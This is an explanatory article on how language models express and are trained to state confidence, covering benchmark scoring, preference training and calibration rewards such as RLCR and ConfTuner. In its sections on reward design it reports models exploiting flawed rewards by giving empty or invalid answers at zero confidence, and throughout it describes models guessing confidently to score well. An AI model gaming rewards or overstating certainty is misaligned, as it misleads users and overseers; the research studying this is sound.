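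One approach compares a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. If both have the same record of the first model's behavior and the first still predicts itself better, it probably has information about itself that isn't in the record. Yona and colleagues cite work of this kind by Binder and colleagues, who conclude that language models can learn about themselves through introspection. The closest evidence about confidence is an older comparison by Kadavath and colleagues, in which two models each predicted their own success slightly better than the other's, though success there meant answering correctly rather than consistently.

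In 2025, Lindsey used another approach, called concept injection. A researcher adds the activation pattern for a known concept to the network without changing the text, then asks the model whether it notices anything. The text gives no clue to the concept, so a correct report has to come from the altered state. Other researchers avoid relying on what models say about themselves by having them play games that reward judging their own confidence well.

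A model that can detect a planted concept can't necessarily detect its own uncertainty, but the method could be adapted to test this. The steering experiments on Gemma already come close, since adding a "low confidence" direction lowered the confidence ratings the model gave when asked. Researchers could try the same with ordinary replies and see whether the model hedges without being asked. However, the added direction might simply make words like "perhaps" more likely, so that the model hedges more without sensing any uncertainty. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the direction also made the model's repeated answers less consistent, and that the hedges appeared mainly on the questions where consistency fell.

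## Why do models so seldom volunteer doubt?

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. The variation also suggests low intrinsic confidence, but the model gave each date without any sign of doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes such behaviour to how developers train and score models. That explains part of it, but preference training probably adds to the problem, and models are also poor at telling which of their answers are wrong. By autumn 2026, however, some leading models were declining to answer far more often than their predecessors.

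### Guesses in the base model

Kalai and colleagues first consider a base model trained on text that contains no errors and plenty of honest "I don't know"s. They prove that even this model will make things up, because writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones, and uses the model to sort them by calling a statement true if its probability is above a cutoff. Then

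rate of false output ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − two corrections

One correction is the number of valid replies divided by the number of possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because 364 dates are wrong. The other measures a weak form of miscalibration, which next-word training tends to keep small. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and makes few spelling mistakes, but nothing in the rest of the text predicts a stranger's birthday.

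For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because every capital appears many times.

The theorem describes base models in a simplified setting and doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished product. A program that answers from a fixed list and says "I don't know" to everything else would never be wrong, but it would be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense because its output wouldn't resemble the training text. Post-training therefore has to move a model away from what next-word training produces, and Kalai and colleagues think the usual scoring discourages this.

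### Scores that favour guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than declining whenever the model has any chance of being right. In the engineer's birth year example, answers of that kind were right 40% of the time. On a hundred such questions, a model that always guessed would score about 40, compared with 0 for a model that always answered "I don't know".

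Kalai and colleagues call their proof trivial, so the argument depends on how common this scoring is. They checked ten benchmarks used by popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains made-up facts.

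SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, does record whether a model declined. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But people often quote only the accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short article that accompanied the paper, shows what this leaves out:

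| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. It attempted 51 more questions in every hundred than the more cautious model but got only two more right. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the ranking. The more cautious model was not especially reliable either, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

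This comparison shows that scoring by accuracy favours guessing, but not that developers made o4-mini guess to raise its score. Kalai and colleagues argue that companies use benchmark scores throughout development to choose data, designs and training methods, so the scores can shape a model indirectly. That is plausible, though they don't test it. There is better evidence that rewards can change how often a model declines to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

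### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. If an error costs L points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · L

which is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). A test designer who wants models to answer only when they are more than t confident should therefore set

L = t / (1 − t)

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model with a 75% chance of being right would break even by answering, because on average it would gain 0.75 points and lose 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The designer can get the same effect without a penalty by giving t points for "I don't know".

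The engineer example shows what the rule requires of a model. Its answers of this kind are right 40% of the time, its intrinsic confidence is 0.6, and it says it is 95% sure:

| Threshold | Penalty | Average score for answering | If it acts on its stated 95% | If it acts on its intrinsic 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Answers | Answers |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | Answers | Answers |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | Answers | Declines |
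| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | Answers | Declines |

Penalizing wrong answers removes a model's reason to guess, but the model can benefit fully only if its confidence is close to its reliability. A model that acts on its stated confidence answers every time and loses heavily. One that acts on its intrinsic confidence avoids the worst losses, but it still answers at a threshold of 0.5, where it should decline.

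Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, with two additions. Each question would state the penalty, and the main benchmarks would adopt the rule, because developers give much less attention to separate tests for hallucination. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model outscores a bold one only if the penalty turns out to be large. If it is stated, a model always does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold set by the penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". An evaluator can check it by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

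### Telling models what an error costs

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, tested the proposal on SimpleQA with four leading models. Each model got the questions first with no mention of the scoring, then again with a line that stated the credit for declining to answer. The paper also tested a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't.

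The table below uses a penalty of 1, so the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The shares of wrong and declined answers follow from the published scores and may be off by a point:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score, penalty unstated | Net score, penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
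| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Three of the four models hardly ever declined to answer when the prompt didn't mention the scoring. All four did better when the prompt stated the penalty, so they had some usable information about their uncertainty that they hadn't volunteered. The consistency check helped further, so a single reply still left out some doubt that a second attempt could reveal.

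Claude Opus 4.5 was the exception, declining a third of the questions without being told the scoring. When prompted to always guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If the whole gain came from questions it had previously declined, about 27% of those guesses were right. Declining them made sense with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, but it withheld some right answers.

Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but they would still have scored higher by never answering. Incentives alone can't easily explain this, because the prompt now penalized wrong answers. The models must also have overestimated their chances of being right or failed to apply the rule. In the earlier experiments on abstention, GPT-4o made the opposite mistake and declined far more often than its instructions required.

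Kalai and colleagues draw a different lesson, about which methods companies will adopt. When the prompt didn't state the scoring, the consistency check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy in all four models, from 49% to 42% in GPT-5. A company competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the prompt stated the scoring, the check improved the results at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is partly a product of the design, because declining can't help there and the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that chose the better of the two answers.

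### What preference training adds

Post-training can discourage doubt, as benchmarks do. In a common form of it, people compare pairs of replies, and a "reward model" is trained to predict which they will prefer. Developers then train the assistant to write replies that score highly on the reward model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this process among the causes of overconfidence, on the grounds that it rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that human raters favour assured answers, and Leng and colleagues reported a similar bias in reward models in 2025.

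Even a mild preference among raters could have a large effect. Suppose they choose the more assured of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time. A standard reward model records this as a difference in score of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training reached the ideal balance, it would multiply the odds of an assured reply by

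exp(0.41 / β)

where β is the weight of that penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a model that used to hedge half the time would hedge less than 2% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and these numbers are invented. But they show that an assistant that almost never hedges isn't proof that people strongly dislike hedging.

The best-known evidence that post-training affects confidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in two charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts compare the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

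This is only indirect evidence about volunteered doubt. The charts describe the probabilities of single letters, and a model with perfect letter probabilities might still never say "I'm not sure". They also cover only one model, from 2023, and outsiders can't easily draw new charts for closed models that don't provide token probabilities. Developers can still get token probabilities from open models, which they can run themselves.

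### Where leading models stand

Yona and colleagues plotted the results of leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most models rarely declined to answer and made many errors. The models that made fewer errors also gave fewer right answers, and none came close to combining high accuracy with few errors. The researchers took this as a sign that models can't separate their errors from their correct answers well enough to achieve both.

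More recent results come from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scores it by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, equivalent to a penalty of 1. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that only three models scored above zero and that the best score was 4.8. The most knowledgeable models were not the most cautious. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 first for accuracy, while Anthropic's models took the top three places for the lowest "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right.

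In spring 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but came only third on the net score, with 20 points, according to Artificial Analysis. In October 2026 the company released a harder version without the questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The published scores are enough to work out roughly how each model divided its answers:

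| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, original version | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Gemini 4 Carbon got about as many questions right as GPT-5.5 had on the easier version, but it gave far fewer wrong answers. More knowledge can't explain that difference. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues argued that most gains in factual accuracy came from expanding models' knowledge, and that models' ability to recognize the limits of that knowledge had improved little. Gemini 4 Carbon's gain, at least, seems to come largely from declining to answer at the right times.

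Carbon may still have declined too often, because the scores don't show how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly. But it can't have been declining at random. About 93% of the answers it gave were right, and declining at random would produce that figure only if it could answer about 93% of all the questions correctly. The most accurate model on the test answered only 68% correctly.

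Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores about nine points higher than Carbon. The two are level when the penalty is a little over half a point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 35%. With a larger penalty, Carbon is better.

The hallucination rate can be misleading by itself. The lowest on v1.1 was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. On an earlier version, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Such a small model can't store much knowledge, so it probably declined to answer nearly every question.

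Results are less favourable on Humanity's Last Exam, where even the leading entry still had a large calibration error in autumn 2026. The test gives no credit for declining to answer, so a model can score well on accuracy even if it judges its own answers poorly.

Companies also differ in which results they emphasise. OpenAI's SimpleQA figures for its two small models come from the GPT-5 system card, the report it published with that model, and include how often each model declined. Kalai and colleagues credit the net score, with its penalty of 1, to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. They cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of reporting SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't give the size of the differences, which a developer needs to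 choose a threshold.

Artificial Analysis has also changed how it scores some longer tasks. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This gives a model a reason to leave out a doubtful detail, but no reason to include it with a warning.

### The case for decisive answers

Developers have a reasonable defence for assistants that simply answer. People ask questions because they want answers, and an assistant that hedges everything doesn't help them decide which answers to trust. An assistant that declines too often also withholds correct answers, as Claude Opus 4.5 did. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify how confident a model should be before it answers, so developers have to choose a default threshold. No single threshold suits every question, because a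 wrong guess about an acronym is usually harmless, while a wrong figure for a lift's weight limit could be dangerous.

It is less clear that users prefer an assured tone. On the AA-Omniscience test, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers more often than its peers and admitted ignorance less often, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. But in April 2026 it ranked only seventh on Text Arena, where people compare two replies without knowing which model wrote them. Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories. The models differ in many other ways, so these rankings don't settle what users want, but they do suggest that readiness to answer isn't enough to win votes.

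In the evidence on scoring, models make better decisions about when to answer once they know the penalty for an error, so they do withhold some doubt that they could act on. They still do poorly when penalties are high, which shows that better incentives alone would not be enough. Neither finding establishes how many right answers users would give up to avoid one wrong one.

The case for decisive answers is also stronger against declining to answer than against hedging. "I think it was 1961, but I'm not certain" still gives the user an answer. Yet the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose gives that sentence the same score as "1961" alone, with one point if the year is right and the full penalty if it is wrong. They acknowledge the problem and would like benchmarks to account for such wording. A score based on stated confidence would do so. Under the Brier score, the penalty for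 a wrong answer is 0.90 at 95% confidence but only 0.16 at 40%.

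## Can training make a model state its confidence?

Because the Brier score depends on the confidence a model states, developers can use it to train models as well as to grade them. They can also write a suitable confidence into example answers and train the model to imitate them. Both approaches can bring stated confidence much closer to accuracy, at least on questions like those used in training. But researchers have nearly always tested the trained models with a prompt that asks for their confidence, so it is less clear whether the models would state their confidence without being asked.

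### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example replies. To teach confidence this way, someone has to choose how confident each example should sound, but no dataset lists how sure a particular model should be of a particular answer. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers, using its average accuracy on groups of similar questions as the labels.

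Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *ConfTuner* that labelling each question with the model's accuracy on its group assumes all the questions in the group are equally hard. Suppose a model gets 70% of its multiplications right. Every multiplication then gets the label 70%, whether 3 × 4 or 38 × 47, and a model that learns the labels perfectly still can't show which products to check.

Later methods label each question separately. In uncertainty distillation, proposed in 2025, developers sample several answers from the model to estimate its initial confidence. They use questions with known answers to convert that confidence into a realistic probability of being right, then train the model to state this probability with its answer. In the engineer example, answers with an initial confidence of 0.6 are right 40% of the time, so the label would be 40%.

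In October 2025 Bryan Eikema and colleagues described a training method that needs no answer key. They sample answers from the model, add hedges such as "possibly" or "likely" to match how consistently the model gives each answer, and train the model on the hedged answers. They report a much smaller faithfulness gap with little change in accuracy. For the engineer's birth year, this method would teach the model a hedge that suits 60%, which is faithful but still too confident.

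Labels based on sampling don't always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a negative result from an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B in roughly this way. The experiment was pre-registered, meaning its plan was recorded before the results came in, so the failure is harder to blame on a badly chosen measure. One possible obstacle is that this model tends to get a question right either every time or never. Labels based on its success rate would then rarely take a middle value, and the model would see few examples of moderate confidence. One experiment on a small model is weak evidence about larger ones.

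### Labels that go stale

A confidence label computed before training can become outdated as training changes the model. If a developer labels the engineer's birth year 40% and then trains the model on a biography that contains the date, the model may learn the date while the label still trains it to state 40% confidence. Fine-tuning on the confidence examples can itself change some of the model's answers.

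The problem is worse when the model is learning to reason, because its accuracy can rise quickly. In one experiment described below, a model's accuracy on a set of questions rose from 39.7% to 62.1%. Labels that matched its accuracy at the start would have been about 22 percentage points too low on average by the end.

A developer could keep recomputing the labels, but sampling takes a lot of compute. SaySelf, an earlier method that Li and colleagues used for comparison, sampled 100 answers to each of 90,000 questions, nine million in all. Alternatively, the developer can have the model answer questions and state its confidence during training, then score each stated confidence against the answer the model just gave, so that the feedback always applies to the current model.

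### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, which favours guessing, as most benchmarks do.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the reward depend on confidence as well. In their method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns

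reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.75 at 0.5. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 0.9 and 0.25 at 0.5.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when the model's stated confidence q equals its true chance p of being right. The remaining p² is an honest model's expected reward. It rises with p, so the model always does better by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

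For the engineer's birth year, where p is 0.4, stating 0.95 earns −0.14 on average, stating 0.6 earns 0.12, and stating 0.4 earns 0.16. With the usual reward, all three would earn 0.4. RLCR therefore rewards calibration, and a model that learned the best policy would state 0.4 even though its answers agree 60% of the time. The calculation identifies that policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

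### Penalties that pay for wrong answers

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, and it might seem a natural substitute for the squared error. A right answer would then earn 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). For any given answer, the model still does best by stating p. But the average reward for doing so is

p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

For an answer that is certainly wrong and labelled 0, this comes to 0. For an even guess honestly labelled 0.5, it comes to 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would therefore earn more by writing down something it knows to be false. Doubling the squared error creates the same problem, as the average rewards for an honest model show:

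| Chance of being right | Squared error | Doubled squared error | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

With the doubled penalty, the model scores better on average by deliberately failing whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct. With the logarithm, that threshold rises to about 65%.

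Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. At any stated confidence q, the calibration penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the bonus for being right. With squared error, the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, the size of the bonus. RLCR therefore uses the largest squared-error penalty that meets the condition. With a logarithmic penalty, the difference grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

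A further experiment tested whether models exploit the flaw. In an artificial task, a model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave the invalid answer nearly every time and got nothing right. The model trained with the squared error got 34.4% right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. But on ordinary factual questions, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty performed well, with 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07.

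Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found the same collapse on realistic questions. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several source paragraphs. Two paragraphs were missing from each question, sometimes including ones the model needed. The table gives accuracy after training:

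| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With squared error (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With doubled squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With logarithm | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected if it gave up where it was likely to fail. Both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, but lowered it only slightly on an easier maths set and on HotpotQA with its paragraphs intact. A developer may therefore not notice the flaw until they move to harder questions.

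When the model gave up, it sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might welcome that reply to a question the model can't answer, but the model also missed most of the easy questions it could have learned to answer. One remedy is to limit how close the stated confidence can get to 0 or 1, and another is to make the penalty smaller. A much weaker logarithmic penalty caused no visible collapse.

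Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards with the threshold penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Suppose an examiner grades each reply at every threshold t from 0 to 1, with one point for a right answer and the usual penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong one. The reply counts as an answer if its stated confidence is above t, and as "I don't know" otherwise. Apart from a possible fixed bonus for correctness, every reward that is safe in their sense is a weighted total of these grades. Weights of 2(1 − t) give the RLCR reward exactly:

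- for a right answer, the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to q, which is 1 − (1 − q)²;
- for a wrong answer, minus the integral of 2t from 0 to q, which is −q².

A model trained this way learns to serve users with different tolerances for error, so nobody has to choose one threshold for all of them.

Changing the weights changes how heavily each kind of mistake is penalized. Giving every threshold the same weight penalizes overconfidence more, and Tan and colleagues found that models trained this way were generally less overconfident. But equal weights can also lower accuracy. On the easy part of DeepMath, accuracy was 33.1% with equal weights, compared with 51.1% with the RLCR reward.

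### Results with RLCR

Damani and colleagues mainly trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had to answer without enough information.

They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the first one's answers. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC, and the last column averages six datasets of trivia, maths, science and common sense that played no part in training:

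| Model | HotpotQA | Six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

RLCR removed almost all the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one point. Part of the benefit carried over to the other datasets, where ordinary training had made calibration worse than in the base model. An average error of 0.21 is still large, though, as the researchers acknowledge.

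A second version was trained on 15,000 maths problems. RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for ordinary training, and cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Here the separate classifier matched RLCR on calibration and was better at discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.78 to RLCR's 0.67, but RLCR needed only one model.

To close that gap, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions with written checks by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC to 0.78 but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model had often found the right answer and then put a stray number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do that raised accuracy to 49.8%.

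RLCR also has the model write a short analysis of what might be wrong before it states a number, but this analysis accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers told the RLCR-trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the ordinarily trained model to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Skipping the analysis also cut the average reply from 249 tokens to 113, which may justify the higher ECE where cost matters.

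The gains depend on the starting model. In Qwen3 8B, RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23, and the AUROC was 0.58.

### Training the confidence alone

If a model already answers well, a developer may want to train only its confidence. But if the reward depends on calibration and not correctness, the easiest way for the model to earn it is to give wrong answers with no confidence. When Damani and colleagues used such a reward on a model that already scored 63%, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which left it with perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

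*Rewarding Doubt*, a 2025 method by Paul Stangel and colleagues, treats a model's stated confidence as a bet on its answer and applies a logarithmic scoring rule, clipped to keep losses finite. At a confidence of 0.9, the model loses 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. At 0.6, the losses are 0.51 and 0.92. Stating 0.9 rather than 0.6 is therefore better only if the answer has more than a 77% chance of being right.

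A developer can train only the stated confidence by applying the reward to that part of the reply. Damani and colleagues did this with a squared-error reward. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right, but not which answers were right. The researchers suspect that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other when a model does both at once, though starting from an already trained model may also have hurt the result.

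ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, uses supervised training but doesn't need a confidence label. The model answers a question and begins to state its confidence. At that point, the network assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner charges every number its squared error, weighted by its probability:

loss = Σ (probability of the number i) · (z − i/100)²

Suppose the model puts 70% probability on stating a confidence of "90" and 30% on "40", and its answer is wrong. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.62. Training reduces this loss by moving probability from "90" to lower numbers. Over many questions, the loss is smallest when all the probability is on the number closest to the true chance of being right. Because the loss includes every number the model could state, the model also learns about confidences it didn't state.

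This means training takes very little data and computing time. ConfTuner needed 2,000 questions, one answer to each and four minutes on four graphics processors, while SaySelf took two hours. But the results varied widely between models. On HotpotQA, the ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 in Ministral 8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 in Qwen2.5 7B. Discrimination improved less than calibration in Llama, where the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74.

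Li and colleagues also trained a Llama model to rate answers from GPT-4o. Across five datasets, its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's own ratings. The Llama model had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, yet it judged GPT-4o's answers slightly better than GPT-4o did. So at least some of what this training teaches must be how to recognise hard questions and doubtful answers, rather than introspection.

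### Adding confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and RLCR rewards it for being confident when it does. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two confidences, a in its answer and r in its reasoning. They keep the RLCR reward and subtract a further penalty:

- if the answer is right, λ₁ · (a − r)², which discourages confidence in an answer that the model thinks it reasoned badly to reach;
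- if the answer is wrong, λ₂ · r², which discourages confidence in the reasoning that led there.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are settings that the developer chooses. Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths and compared accuracy and ECE on maths and on six other datasets:

| Training | Maths | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 56.9% / 0.40 | 47.6% / 0.50 |
| RLCR | 54.8% / 0.22 | 46.0% / 0.20 |
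| RL-ARC | 56.5% / 0.18 | 47.3% / 0.16 |

In this comparison, RLCR lowered accuracy by about two points, a larger drop than in its developers' maths experiment, and RL-ARC recovered most of the loss. RL-ARC did not improve discrimination on the other datasets, where both methods had an AUROC of 0.54. With Qwen3 8B, however, it raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69 on those datasets and from 0.76 to 0.83 on maths.

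RL-ARC's extra penalties also favour some underconfidence. With both weights set to 1, a model with an even chance of being right gets the highest average reward by stating 0.4 for its answer and 0.2 for its reasoning. Stating the accurate 0.5 for its answer gets slightly less. Smaller weights would weaken this effect. Because the models in these tests were overconfident, a general lowering of stated confidence could account for part of the lower ECE.

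No one checks the reasoning during this training, so r is only the model's own estimate of how good its reasoning is. Lee and Lee did find that r matched the quality of the reasoning better after training, but they used another language model to judge that quality, and they acknowledge that the judge makes errors.

### Several answers with probabilities

Even a model trained with RLCR sometimes gives high confidence to contradictory answers in separate attempts. On unfamiliar datasets, its confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. Puri, Damani and colleagues train a model to list several possible answers in a single reply, with a confidence for each, in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026). For the engineer's birth year, the ideal reply might give 1961 at 40%, 1963 at 25% and 1959 at 10%, leaving 25% for all other years.

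The reward for a reply with K answers extends the RLCR formula:

reward = (number of right answers) − (1/K) · Σ (qᵢ − zᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the confidence in one answer and zᵢ indicates whether that answer is right. An additional reward for correct formatting encourages the model to give different answers.

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B to give three answers on each of three kinds of task. One was to list plausible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, where several can be acceptable. The others were HotpotQA questions with paragraphs missing, which have one right answer, and short programming tasks, which many different programs can solve. They compared the result with three separate replies from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. In each cell, the figure for separate replies comes first:

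| | Diagnoses | HotpotQA, incomplete | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of right answers | 0.65 / 0.77 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.89 / 1.38 |
| Accuracy of the top answer | 55% / 43% | 17% / 19% | 27% / 48% |
| ECE of the top answer | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.13 / 0.31 | 0.53 / 0.37 |
| Tokens used | 1,378 / 510 | 1,782 / 622 | 518 / 251 |

A single reply listing three answers included more correct answers and used less than half the tokens. For diagnoses, though, the top answer was less accurate, so a user who read only that answer would be worse off.

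Calibration got worse on the incomplete questions because the model tended to make its confidences in its three answers add up to 1. The right answer was among the three only 27% of the time, so the total should have averaged about 0.27. The researchers print a sample reply with the same problem. It gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30, which leaves no probability for any other illness.

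Training reportedly failed to stop the model from stating probabilities that add up to 1 across its answers, and the reward may partly explain why. Suppose the true chances are 0.15, 0.07 and 0.05, and the model states 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The miscalibration lowers the reward by only about 0.06 points on average, while one right answer adds a full point. A heavier penalty might help, but it would have to stay small enough that wrong answers don't increase the reward. Another option would be to add a "none of these" line, where the model could put the remaining probability.

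### Whether the confidence appears unasked

These methods mostly teach a model what to state when a prompt asks for its confidence. Whether it would state anything in an ordinary conversation is a separate matter:

| Method | Where the request comes from |
|---|---|
| RLCR | A system prompt that requires an answer, an analysis and a confidence |
| ConfTuner | A prompt for a percentage, a level or an expression of uncertainty |
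| RL-ARC | A prompt for confidence in the reasoning and in the answer |
| Several answers | A prompt for three answers, each with a confidence |
| Eikema and colleagues' hedges | None needed in principle, since the hedge is part of the answer the model learns to give |

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR with the same system prompts they had used in training. That training doesn't teach the model what to do without the prompt, so it might keep the format or drop it.

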